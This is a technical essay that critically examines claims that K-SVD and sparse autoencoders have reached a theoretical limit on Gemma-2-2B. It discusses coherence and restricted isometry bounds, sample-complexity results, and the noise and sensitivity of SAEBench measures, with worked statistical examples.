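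The assumption y ≈ Dx may limit both methods. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and a dictionary has twelve atoms spaced evenly around that circle, with one active at a time and only positive coefficients. A point halfway between two atoms is 15° from each and loses sin² 15°, or about 7%, of its squared length. No algorithm can reduce this worst-case loss with twelve atoms if only one is active. Allowing two active atoms removes the error, but the code still splits one continuous quantity into twelve separate features. Showing that this limit matters would require a method that does better on the same task without the linear assumption. If a sparse linear dictionary matched that method, it would be evidence against the limit.

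Finally, a benchmark has a highest attainable score. Accuracy on a probing test cannot exceed 100%, and wrong labels may lower the practical maximum. Scoring an oracle, a dictionary that is correct by construction, can show what that maximum is. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, builds one for artificial data. Its atoms are 4,096 of the 16,384 true feature directions, and its codes are the exact strengths of those features. If a trained dictionary scores as well as the oracle, the test cannot register further improvement. If any dictionary exceeds the claimed maximum by more than the test's noise, the claim is wrong.

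The phrase "given the problem size" fits a limit on identification or reconstruction, whereas "these metrics" refers to benchmark scores. Valentin and colleagues have theory about identification and reconstruction, and they have measured benchmark scores, but they have little that connects the two. Their theory relates recovery to the number of dimensions, atoms and samples, but it does not give a maximum for absorption or autointerpretability. To make the connection, they would need to know how each score changes as a dictionary recovers more true features.

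The gaps on autointerpretability and absorption also rule out the broadest claim, that both methods are near the limit on every measure. A claim limited to the measures on which the methods roughly tie is more plausible.

### What two similar scores can establish

If one method scores 0.80 on a test and another scores 0.81, the best possible score is at least 0.81. The closeness of the two scores does not show that 0.90 is unattainable, and a third method scoring 0.80 would not show it either. A limit is an upper bound on the best possible score, and each of these results gives only a lower bound.

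A proof can set an upper bound for every method that meets its assumptions. An oracle can show how much room for improvement current methods have. Without either, researchers have to rely on repeated failures to do better, which are weaker evidence. How much those failures count depends on how hard people tried and how different their methods were. A single better method under the same conditions would overturn the conclusion that a limit has been reached.

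Two methods can also perform similarly when much better results are possible. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a classical dictionary learning method and several SAEs recovered the features about equally badly on artificial data with 5,000 true features. An oracle that had the true dictionary and solved for each code separately recovered them almost perfectly. The embeddings therefore contained enough information to find the codes, which rules out a limit on coding. But the oracle did not have to learn its dictionary, so the result does not show that any algorithm could have learned it from the same samples.

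The same researchers' classical method, with 16,384 atoms, also beat a TopK SAE on the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Valentin and colleagues used. It was more accurate on all eight text classification datasets, averaging 95.8% against 94.6%, with standard errors of only about 0.05 percentage points over three training runs. That SAE therefore had not reached the maximum accuracy on this test, which differs from SAEBench's usual sparse probing because the classifier used the whole code, not just one or a few latents.

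### Other reasons for the scores to agree

K-SVD and SAEs have nearly the same objective, a low squared error with few active atoms, so similar scores are unsurprising if both methods achieve it reasonably well. The agreement would then mean that both are good at minimising the error, and any fault in the objective would affect both.

One such fault comes from massive activations, extremely large values that can dominate the variation among a model's embeddings. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. They found that a dictionary could explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. These figures are consistent if the dominant direction holds about 99.88% of the variance and the dictionary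 reconstructs it perfectly, because a third of the remaining 0.12% is 0.04%. Two dictionaries could therefore both get nearly perfect scores and still differ a great deal outside the dominant direction.

Whether this affects the K-SVD comparison depends on the embeddings. Valentin and colleagues' formula for variance explained gives each coordinate equal weight, so one huge coordinate affects it less. The squared error that both methods minimise during training is not weighted this way, so a huge coordinate can affect it more.

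The methods could also share a wrong assumption. If the model stores some features as circles, or in other shapes that a single direction cannot capture, both methods will break them into pieces. The pieces may even be similar, since both methods look for directions that reduce squared error. Using a different optimiser would not reveal this problem.

The benchmark may also be insensitive. If a clearly better dictionary would raise a score by 0.01 and random variation is 0.03, two methods will look tied even if one has found many more of the true features.

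Finally, both methods may score well for reasons unrelated to true features. In sparse probing, for example, a few of the thousands of latents may separate two groups of texts well even if the dictionary as a whole is wrong. Reconstruction scores can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAE designs that explained nearly the same share of variance recovered very different shares of the true features in artificial data. To test for this on real models, they trained SAEs with some parts kept at or close to their random starting values. If such an SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score is not good evidence that training has found the model's features.

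### How much the agreement is worth

Agreement between different methods is still evidence. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* discusses a case in which several ways of measuring Avogadro's number gave the same answer. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this would be a miracle if matter were not made of molecules and atoms. Valentin and colleagues' inference has a similar form, but agreement on a benchmark is less surprising, because competent dictionary methods may score within a narrow range for many reasons, while the measurements of Avogadro's number could have differed wildly.

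It also matters how the methods differ. On an explanatory account like the one in Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, a second method adds support to the extent that it rules out another explanation for the first result. K-SVD and SAEs search for a solution in different ways, so their agreement can help rule out a bad search. But they share an objective and a linear model, and on Gemma a benchmark, so a fault in any of these could still explain why they agree.

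A small example from Tang and colleagues shows why the difference in search matters. The two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. One latent fires for both features and rebuilds each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other never fires. The total squared error is 1, although a perfect solution exists. No change to the first latent can reduce the error, and gradient descent does not change the second because it is never active. They prove that imperfect solutions of this general kind are widespread.

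K-SVD would escape this trap. Suppose its atoms are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit picks the atom with the larger inner product, so it uses the first atom for (1, 0), where the inner products are 0.71 and 0.6, and the second for (0, 1), where they are 0.71 and 0.8. The dictionary update then moves each atom onto the one feature it represents, and the error falls to zero. K-SVD has other weaknesses, such as near-duplicate atoms and early picks that it cannot undo. If SAEs were badly stuck on Gemma, K-SVD should therefore get noticeably different scores on at least some measures. This is the best reason to take the agreement seriously, but it is not conclusive, because different bad solutions can have similar scores.

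Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much to change one's mind. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates from data. Suppose the probability that both methods are near some specified limit is 0.3 before seeing the comparison. If they are near it, they agree with probability 0.9. If they are not, they still agree with probability 0.6, because of all the other explanations. After seeing them agree, the probability that they are near the limit is

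(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

The comparison has raised the probability only from 0.30 to 0.39. The weak point is the 0.6 probability that the methods would agree even if they were not near the limit. One way to arrive at that number is to suppose a 50% chance that a shared fault, such as an insensitive benchmark, makes them agree every time, and that without the fault they agree only 20% of the time. The average of 1 and 0.2 is 0.6.

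Now suppose a control rules out the shared fault, and that this result was equally likely whether or not the methods are near the limit. The 0.6 falls to 0.2, and the probability becomes

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

Repeating the comparison without the control raises the probability much less. If the methods agreed again on a second language model, with the same benchmark, it would rise only from 0.39 to 0.40, because a shared fault would produce both agreements. If the agreements were independent, it would rise to 0.49. The possibility of a shared fault is one reason why the similar results on Pythia-160M add little to those on Gemma.

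### Controls for each explanation

The table pairs each rival explanation with a control. The explanations in the last two rows are that different bad solutions have similar scores and that differences between the experiments happen to cancel out.

| Rival explanation | Control | Outcome that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods minimise nearly the same objective, and a low error does not require the true features | Train both on artificial data from a known dictionary, and measure error and recovery separately | Both have low error but recover few true atoms |
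| One dominant direction hides differences in reconstruction | Remove the first principal component before training and scoring, as Delisle and Tan do for training | Scores that were close move apart |
| Both share a wrong assumption about features | Compare them with a method that does not make the assumption, on the same task | The other method does clearly better |
| The benchmark is insensitive | Score deliberately damaged dictionaries and, on artificial data, a perfect oracle, as Chanin does; repeat the scoring with new random seeds | Damaged, trained and perfect dictionaries get similar scores, or the noise is as large as the differences |
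| Good scores do not depend on true features | Train partly random dictionaries like those of Korznikov and colleagues | They score about as well as fully trained ones |
| The methods are stuck in different bad solutions with similar scores | Start each method from the other's dictionary and, on artificial data, from the true one; compare the atoms | A new start gives a lower error, or few atoms match |
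| Advantages and disadvantages cancel out | Give both methods the same data, coding method and rule on negative coefficients | One method moves clearly ahead |

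## Work out what theory rules out at these sizes

Valentin and colleagues support their suggestion of a theoretical limit with published results about when a sparse code is unique, how many samples it takes to learn a dictionary, and how hard the computation is. They don't put their own values of d, m, k and n into the formulas. With those values, none of the results establishes a limit at the sizes they tested, although some indicate where a limit would be more plausible.

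### When the dictionary determines the code

Suppose someone knows the dictionary, and an embedding is exactly a sum of k of its atoms. Valentin and colleagues cite a condition from Tropp and Gilbert (2007) under which no other code is as sparse and orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right one:

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where the coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms.

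To see why, let a be the absolute value of the largest coefficient. The inner product of that coefficient's atom with the embedding is at least a − (k − 1)μa in absolute value, because each of the other active atoms can cancel at most μa of it. An inactive atom's inner product is at most kμa in absolute value. The algorithm therefore picks an active atom whenever 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. After each pick, the residual is still a weighted sum of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again. Plain matching pursuit, which DB-KSVD uses, also picks only active atoms under this condition, but its coefficients can be slightly wrong when it stops.

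The three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a coherence of 0.8, so the condition holds only for k = 1. This fits the earlier example, where the embedding (2.2, 1.6) had several exact codes with two atoms.

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions cannot have zero coherence. To see how small it can be, put all the inner products between atoms in an m × m matrix. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues sum to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries therefore sum to at least m²/d. Subtracting the m diagonal entries and dividing by the m(m − 1) others gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of that average:

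μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

This is the Welch bound. The table applies it to the settings that Valentin and colleagues tested.

| Model | d | m | Lowest possible coherence | Largest k with a guarantee | k tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2304 | 4096 | 0.0138 | 36 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2304 | 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 4096 | 0.0325 | 15 | 20, 40, 80 |
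| DINOv2-B | 768 | 4096 | 0.0325 | 15 | 16, 32, 64 |
| DINOv2-S | 384 | 4096 | 0.0486 | 10 | 16, 32, 64 |

Only k = 20 on Gemma is within the range of the guarantee, and even there the dictionary would have to be close to ideal, with every pair of atoms having an inner product below 1/39, or about 0.026. Among 4096 random directions in 2304 dimensions, the largest inner product is typically about 0.11, which gives a guarantee only up to four or five active atoms.

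The DB-KSVD dictionaries with 4096 atoms do much worse because some of their atoms point in almost the same direction. If any two atoms have an inner product of 1/3 or more, the condition covers only a single active atom, so these dictionaries have no guarantee at any k that Valentin and colleagues tested.

### Why leaving the guarantee is not a limit

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a Gemma embedding with 40 active atoms may still be recoverable even though the guarantee only covers up to 36.

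The condition is very conservative because it allows for the worst possible combination of overlaps. Take k = 40, equal coefficients of 1 and an ideal dictionary with μ = 0.0138. An inactive atom could have an inner product of up to 0.55 with the embedding, but only if all 40 overlaps had matching signs. If the signs vary at random, the overlaps mostly cancel, and a typical value is about 0.09. An active atom's inner product would usually be close to 1, so the algorithm could easily tell active atoms from inactive ones.

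Coherence can also misrepresent a whole dictionary because it depends only on the worst pair of atoms. A dictionary of 4096 atoms has about 8.4 million pairs, and one pair of near-duplicates removes the guarantee for every embedding, including those that use neither atom. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this and call coherence a "blunt instrument".

Near-duplicate atoms cause ambiguity for the embeddings that use them. If two unit-length atoms have an inner product of 0.99, their tips are only 0.14 apart. When one is active with strength 1, noise of more than 0.07 toward the other makes the other fit better. If the model has one feature where DB-KSVD learned two atoms, the algorithm caused the ambiguity, and a better dictionary would remove it. The ambiguity would limit recovery only if the model's own features were that close together.

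Proving that the features can't be extracted would require showing that two different sparse codes both occur in practice and give indistinguishable embeddings. Nobody has shown this for Gemma at k = 40 or 80.

### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property is a more precise tool because it covers whole groups of atoms. A dictionary has this property for s atoms, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

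for every code z with at most s nonzero coefficients. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code.

For codes with k active atoms, the useful case is s = 2k, because the difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero coefficients. If δ is below 1, the dictionary cannot map a nonzero difference to zero, so two different codes cannot give the same embedding. A smaller δ also keeps the embeddings further apart, which makes the codes less sensitive to noise.

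Random directions show how much this can improve on coherence. With k = 20, s is 40. For a typical set of 40 random directions in 2304 dimensions, the squared length of any combination differs by at most about 28% from what it would be if the directions were orthogonal. The worst-case bound from coherence is the largest overlap in the dictionary, 0.11, multiplied by 39, which is over 400% and too loose to be useful.

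Shi and colleagues note that restricted isometry can guarantee recovery for larger values of k than coherence can, since coherence only works up to about √d when there are many more features than dimensions. With a suitable dictionary, sparse optimisation can recover every code if d is at least some constant times k·ln(m/k). For Gemma, with m = 16,384 and k = 80, k·ln(m/k) is about 426, so its 2304 dimensions would be enough if the constant were below about 5.4. For DINOv2-S at k = 64, k·ln(m/k) is 266, so its 384 dimensions would be enough only if the constant were below 1.5. A limit on finding codes is therefore more plausible for DINOv2-S than for Gemma, but this calculation does not establish one for either, because the condition, like the coherence condition, is sufficient but not necessary for recovery.

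Restricted isometry is much harder to check than coherence, which takes one matrix multiplication. Checking it directly for s = 40 in a dictionary of 4096 atoms means examining about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of atoms. Sampling some of these sets can disprove the property if one of them violates it, but cannot prove that it holds. Valentin and colleagues leave restricted isometry to future research, although others have measured an approximate version on SAEs.

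If two unit-length atoms have an inner product of 0.99, their difference has squared length 0.02, while the code that produces it has squared length 2, so the constant δ must be at least 0.99. The DB-KSVD dictionaries with near-duplicates would therefore fail any useful version of this test too.

Shi and colleagues also report an impossibility result for a narrower class of methods, those that read features back with a single linear map. To recover every combination of k features to within a fixed error, any such map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². The proof applies only when k is at most of the order of the logarithm of the number of features. It does not apply directly to the methods compared here, because SAEs add a threshold or a TopK step and DB-KSVD uses matching pursuit.

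### How many embeddings learning requires

Everything so far assumed a known dictionary. In *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015) studied how accurately any method could learn a dictionary from n noisy samples, even with unlimited computation. They constructed a set of dictionaries far enough apart that an accurate learner could tell which one had produced the data. They then used Fano's inequality, from information theory, to show that too few samples do not contain enough information to identify the dictionary reliably.

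Their measure of error is the squared distance between the learned and true dictionaries, summed over all atoms. In the worst case, and once n is large enough, the expected error of any method is at least

(1/320) × (2m/(SNR·n·d)) × (m(d − 1)/10 − 1) ≈ m²/(1600·SNR·n).

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average squared length of Dx divided by that of the noise. If a true dictionary accounts for 80% of the squared length of the embeddings, the SNR is 4.

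One factor of m appears because, with k fixed, a wider dictionary uses each atom in a smaller share of the samples (k/m), which leaves less data about each atom. The other appears because the total error is a sum over more atoms. Going from m = 4096 to m = 16,384 therefore requires 16 times as much data to keep the total error constant. Keeping the average error per atom constant, which is more relevant for judging whether individual atoms are right, requires only four times as much.

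The bound allows almost perfect recovery from the 2.6 million embeddings used for DB-KSVD. With m = 4096 and SNR = 4, it implies a total squared error of at least 0.001, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per atom, where every atom has length 1. At m = 16,384 the minimum is still only about 10⁻⁶ per atom. Although m² is 17 million at m = 4096, this doesn't show that 2.6 million embeddings were too few, because it leaves out the bound's constant.

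With m = 4096 atoms, the bound would allow an average squared error of 0.01 per atom, an angle of about 6°, from just 64 embeddings. That is too few, because with 20 active atoms in each embedding, it would take at least 205 embeddings for every atom to appear even once. Jung and colleagues say that a constant in their general bound is an artifact of the proof and might be improved. The proof also assumes a learner that knows the true codes, and derives a minimum error even in that case. The bound therefore holds for real learners, which have less information, but it leaves out most of what makes dictionary learning hard.

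Results on how many samples are sufficient don't settle the matter either. Jung and colleagues cite a proof that a number of samples proportional to m³d is enough for the usual objective to have a local minimum near the true dictionary. Ignoring the constant, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ embeddings for Gemma at m = 4096. The 2.6 million embeddings used for DB-KSVD and the 500 million used for the SAEs are both above the number proven necessary and far below the number proven sufficient.

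### Do the assumptions fit language models?

Valentin and colleagues mistakenly write that the m² result assumes Gaussian coefficients. Jung and colleagues use that assumption only in a separate bound for very noisy data. The two groups also define the signal-to-noise ratio differently. Valentin and colleagues divide the variance of a nonzero coefficient by the variance of one coordinate of the noise, which makes their ratio about d/k times as large as Jung and colleagues' ratio. At d = 2304 and k = 20, that factor is about 115, so anyone who uses the formula needs to check which ratio it takes.

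The result does make several other assumptions:

- The true dictionary satisfies restricted isometry with δ of at most ½.
- Every set of k atoms is equally likely to be active.
- The nonzero coefficients have mean zero and equal variance, and are independent of one another.
- The noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction.
- The samples are independent.

Embeddings from a language model probably violate most of these assumptions. For instance, tokens from the same document are related, and if features have only positive strengths, as SAEs assume, their coefficients do not have mean zero.

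The assumption about which atoms are active matters most. With m = 4096 and k = 20, it implies that each atom is active in about 0.5% of embeddings, or about 12,800 times in DB-KSVD's training data. Real features can be far rarer. A feature that occurs in one token out of ten million has about a 77% chance of never appearing in DB-KSVD's 2.6 million training embeddings, in which case no algorithm could learn its direction from them. It would appear about 50 times in the 500 million embeddings used for the SAEs.

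This limit is statistical and does not depend on the details of the algorithm. But the two methods on Gemma used different amounts of training data, so the limit differs between them and cannot be a single limit that both have reached.

### What the flat curves show

Theory predicts that a wider dictionary needs more data, yet DB-KSVD's reconstruction measures levelled off after about 1.3 million embeddings at both widths. Valentin and colleagues call this an empirical observation, "not a rigorous sample complexity analysis". A flat curve does not show that the algorithm has identified the dictionary.

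The curves measure how well the dictionary reconstructs embeddings, while the theory is about how close its atoms are to the true ones. In Valentin and colleagues' test on artificial data, several runs converged to the same error even though a better solution existed, which would also produce a flat curve.

Rare features also have very little effect on reconstruction. Suppose a feature is active in one token out of 100,000 and accounts for 5% of the embedding's squared length on that token. Missing it would reduce the overall share of squared length explained by about 0.00005 percentage points. Missing a thousand such features would lower it by only 0.05 points.

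A third reason is how DB-KSVD uses its data. Each iteration takes a new batch of 65,536 embeddings, so the number of iterations and the amount of data rise together, and the curve cannot show which of the two stopped helping. The algorithm also computes each new atom from the current batch. Earlier batches affect the result only through the codes, so their information about an atom's direction does not simply accumulate.

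This could create a plateau that does not depend on the total amount of data. If the codes were correct and the noise equally strong in every direction, the squared error of an atom estimated from one batch would be roughly m divided by the product of the batch size and the signal-to-noise ratio. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, the squared error would be 0.016 for m = 4096 and 0.063 for m = 16,384, or angles of about 7° and 14°. Running more batches of the same size would not reduce these errors.

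One could test this explanation by using larger batches. Valentin and colleagues timed DB-KSVD on batches of about a million embeddings, 16 times the usual size. They estimate that 40 iterations with a GPU would take about 3 hours 15 minutes for 4096 atoms and 7 hours 15 minutes for 16,384. If reconstruction or the benchmark scores improved, the original plateau was partly due to batch size. Training on two separate samples and comparing the atoms would be more informative than another reconstruction curve, although two runs can learn the same wrong atoms.

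### Two relations to correct

The Stanford AI Lab blog post reverses both scaling relations. It gives the number of recoverable concepts per sample as proportional to the square of the embedding dimension d, but under the coherence condition the guaranteed number, k, grows with the square root of d. Doubling d therefore raises k by about 40%, whereas the post's relation would quadruple it.

The other reversal concerns the number of samples, n. In Jung and colleagues' bound, the number of atoms, m, grows with the square root of n, so four times as much data would allow about twice as many atoms at the same total error, not 16 times as many.

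These errors could badly mislead someone planning an experiment, because they make extra data and dimensions look much more useful than they are. The corrected √d relation describes where one guarantee stops applying, but restricted isometry allows k to grow almost in proportion to d. The corrected √n relation is for total error. If the goal is a fixed average error per atom, the bound allows m to grow in proportion to n.

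### Hard to compute and impossible to know

Sparse coding and dictionary learning are NP-hard in the worst case, but this does not mean that typical instances are hard or that the data lack the information needed to solve them.

If the dictionary satisfies the coherence condition and the embedding has an exact code with 20 atoms, orthogonal matching pursuit finds that code in 20 steps, so this version of the problem is easy.

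The reverse can also happen. In the earlier example, three equally active features at 120° to one another cancel out, leaving an embedding of zero. The calculation is trivial, but no amount of computing power can recover the features from that embedding.

If K-SVD and SAEs score alike because the data contain too little information, better algorithms won't help. If they score alike because both use shortcuts on a computationally hard problem, better solutions exist, and a better algorithm, a better starting point or more computation might find them. NP-hardness can explain why both methods fall short of the best solution, but it is not evidence that they have reached it.

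### Poor solutions that training can settle on

The earlier example of an SAE stuck with one latent for two features is a case of a general theorem. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang et al., 2025, original title) proves it for a simplified loss. The paper describes a solution by its activation pattern, which lists the features that activate each latent when they occur alone. Suppose that in some pattern each feature activates exactly one latent, at least one latent responds to several features, and some encoder can produce the pattern. Then there is a solution with that pattern whose error is positive, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce that error.

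The paper calls this a spurious partial minimum. Its first version called such solutions local minima, which is a stronger claim, because a partial minimum might still improve if both parts changed together. It is therefore less certain than the theorem might suggest that gradient descent would get stuck at each one.

Tang and colleagues use the same approach to explain absorption. Suppose one latent responds to four breeds of dog. They prove that if an encoder can produce this grouping, another encoder can produce one in which a separate latent responds to Border Collies and the "dog" latent responds only to the other three breeds. Absorption can therefore happen in many ways when a concept has natural subcategories.

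The main weakness is how sparse the features have to be. The simplified loss counts only inputs with one active feature and treats the rest as negligible. Whether this is a good approximation depends on how many features are active at once. Tang and colleagues argue that it is good for real embeddings because each feature is absent from almost all inputs. But with 4096 features and an average of 20 active, each feature is absent 99.5% of the time, and if features are active independently, only about four inputs in 100 million have exactly one active. The simplified loss therefore depends on inputs that would almost never occur at the sparsities used on Gemma.

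In a more directly relevant experiment, they trained SAEs with 131,072 latents for 30,000 steps on embeddings from a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one run, after the first 5,000 steps, they periodically reinitialized dead latents to target parts of the embeddings that the SAE was reconstructing badly. This run reached a lower final loss than ordinary training, so the ordinary SAE had not reached the lowest error possible for its design and number of latents.

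The theorem does not cover K-SVD, which has no trained encoder. But K-SVD alternates between updating codes and updating atoms, so it can also stop where neither update helps on its own, even if changing both at once would. Neither method is guaranteed to stop close to the best solution.

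## Check that the benchmark can tell good dictionaries from poor ones

Theory does not set a ceiling at the sizes tested on Gemma, so the claim of a limit rests mostly on benchmark scores. Those scores are weaker evidence if they vary a lot by chance or if a poor dictionary also scores well.

### How much a score varies by chance

Most SAEBench scores depend on random choices. Autointerpretability, for example, covers a random sample of 1,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues wanted every measure to be reproducible, and with a fixed random seed the same SAE gets the same score each time. But another seed would give a different score, so repeating the test with one seed doesn't show how much the score varies.

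In an audit from May 2026, Chanin measured this variation by scoring one SAE five times, changing only the seed. The SAE comes from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, and has about 65,000 latents. It was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer used in the K-SVD comparison. The standard deviation of the five scores was 0.004 for autointerpretability, 0.009 for sparse probing with one latent, 0.008 for spurious correlation removal with ten latents removed, and 0.001 for RAVEL's main score.

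If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation √2·s. For a two-sided test at the 95% level, with s estimated from five runs, the multiplier is 2.78. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs is therefore

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

This gives 0.016 for autointerpretability, 0.035 for one-latent sparse probing, 0.031 for spurious correlation removal and 0.004 for RAVEL. A smaller gap between two dictionaries could easily be due to the seed.

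The thresholds are only a rough guide for other dictionaries. On a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, the standard deviation (s) for one-latent probing was 0.004 instead of 0.009, which would lower the threshold to about 0.016. Averaging several runs also lowers the threshold, to about 2.3s for three runs of each SAE and 1.5s for five by Chanin's formula, although the paper's text gives lower figures of 1.6s and 1.0s.

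A better test helps even more. SAEBench now includes a second version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the classifiers more carefully. Its threshold for one latent is 0.004, about a ninth of the original's. Anyone repeating the K-SVD comparison should use this version.

Chanin used new seeds to repeat four of the six measures that Valentin and colleagues used: autointerpretability, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and RAVEL. Chanin tracked loss recovered, along with other core measures, only during training, and left out absorption on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific fault and does not measure general quality. This gap is unfortunate because absorption is the measure on which the wider DB-KSVD dictionaries did much better than most SAEs.

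### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Even a benchmark with low noise may fail to separate good dictionaries from poor ones if their scores are close together. To check for this, Chanin trained two groups of 32,768-latent SAEs on the same layer of Gemma and scored them repeatedly during training.

One group contained four deliberately different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. One SAE of each design had 50 active latents and the other had 100. For each measure, Chanin compared the spread among the four SAEs with the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The spread was 14 times the fluctuation for variance explained and about 4 times for one-latent sparse probing, but only 1.8 times for autointerpretability.

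The other group contained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, with three training runs of each. Chanin split the variation in every score into parts due to the setting, the training seed and the checkpoint. In simulations with pure noise, the setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation less than once in a thousand trials. In the real scores, it exceeded 20% for only 7 of 34 measures, counting the same test at different settings separately. The seven were three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that ever fire, the larger sparse probing test at two settings, and RAVEL's main score.

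RAVEL is therefore the only one of the six measures in the K-SVD comparison that clearly separated these SAEs. The setting explained 25% of the variation in RAVEL, 16% in both autointerpretability and the measure based on the model's prediction loss, 9% in spurious correlation removal with ten latents, and 5% in one-latent sparse probing. The training seed explained 71% of the variation in one-latent sparse probing. These percentages are imprecise because there were only three seeds.

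The reconstruction measures put the four Matryoshka SAEs in the same order for all three seeds, so there were at least some real differences between them. But those differences may not matter for interpretability, in which case a measure that fails to separate the SAEs could be right.

The measures also ranked the SAEs differently. Chanin calculated the rank correlation between each pair of informative measures' orderings of the four SAEs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. In the similar group, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten was −0.4.

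How much this matters for the K-SVD comparison depends on how large a quality difference we want to detect. If K-SVD and SAEs differed as much as a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE do, several measures would probably show it, but the benchmark could fail to detect an improvement of the size that SAE researchers usually look for.

Spurious correlation removal has a more basic problem. With ten latents removed, the scores of both BatchTopK SAEs fell during training, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The faster decline totals about 0.09 over the run, three times the smallest reliable difference, even though reconstruction kept improving. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, which Valentin and colleagues did not use, fell during training for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. Chanin advises against using either measure. If more training can lower a score, a tie on it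 is poor evidence that two dictionaries are equally good, and even poorer evidence that both are near the best possible.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

If two scores do not differ significantly, it does not follow that the true scores are equal. A significance test starts by assuming that they are equal, then calculates how surprising the observed gap would be. When the benchmark is noisy, almost any gap would be unsurprising. For instance, when spurious correlation removal is run with 500 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is 0.086, so scores of 0.30 and 0.37 would not differ significantly even if one dictionary were truly better.

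In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least this large, rather than zero, and the researcher uses the data to try to rule this out in both directions. At the 5% level, this usually means calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that it lies entirely within the margin.

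Suppose the margin for one-latent sparse probing is 0.02, and two dictionaries score 0.735 and 0.730 in one run each. With s = 0.009 estimated from five runs, the 90% interval is

0.005 ± 2.13 × √2 × 0.009 = 0.005 ± 0.027,

or from −0.022 to 0.032. This includes zero, so the difference is not significant. It also extends beyond 0.02 on both sides, so the dictionaries have not passed as equivalent either. The honest conclusion is that the test was too noisy to decide.

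Now suppose each dictionary gets five runs and the averages are again 0.735 and 0.730. The interval shrinks to 0.005 ± 0.011, or −0.006 to 0.016. It lies entirely within the margin, so the dictionaries count as equivalent on this measure.

The table applies the same calculation to four measures. The last two columns give the largest observed gap that would still establish equivalence within 0.02.

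| Measure | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference, one run each | Largest gap that passes, one run each | Largest gap that passes, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.008 | 0.031 | none | 0.011 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.009 | 0.035 | none | 0.009 |

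With only one run per dictionary, identical scores on either of the last two measures might not be enough to show that two dictionaries are equivalent. Using a margin of 0.02 for every measure is also a simplification. The average score for spurious correlation removal was 0.174, so the margin is more than a tenth of that score.

The researcher has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the scores, because afterward they could easily pick one just wide enough to declare a tie. Without a margin, readers can't take "competitive" in the K-SVD comparison as a finding of equivalence.

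These calculations cover only the noise in scoring two particular dictionaries. A claim about K-SVD and SAEs as methods also has to allow for differences between training runs. For a fully trained BatchTopK SAE, Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds on one-latent probing, nearly three times the scoring noise. If both methods varied that much, bringing the interval within ±0.02 would take 11 runs of each, even if their measured averages were identical. If the methods were equal, about 30 runs of each would give an 80% chance of the interval falling within that range.

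Thirty runs of DB-KSVD at its smallest setting would take about four hours. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours of GPU time for each SAE, so thirty SAEs would take about 360 hours. That is a lot of compute but still feasible, and using smaller SAEs or the less noisy probing test would reduce it.

### What partly random dictionaries score

A measure also needs a known score for a poor dictionary. If a dictionary that has learned very little scores 0.69 and a fully trained one scores 0.72, there is little room for two trained methods to score differently.

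To check whether benchmarks can detect a poor dictionary, Chanin damaged a trained SAE with 16,384 latents. In one version, the atoms were shuffled, so each latent fired on the same texts as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. RAVEL's main score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and spurious correlation removal fell from 0.208 to about zero. But sparse probing with five latents only went from 0.858 to 0.857, and autointerpretability stayed at 0.790. These last two tests depend only on when a latent fires, which in an SAE is determined by the encoder, so an SAE whose atoms are all wrong would still score well on them.

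For DB-KSVD, the atoms do affect both tests, because matching pursuit uses them to find the codes. The same score can therefore reflect different things in the two methods.

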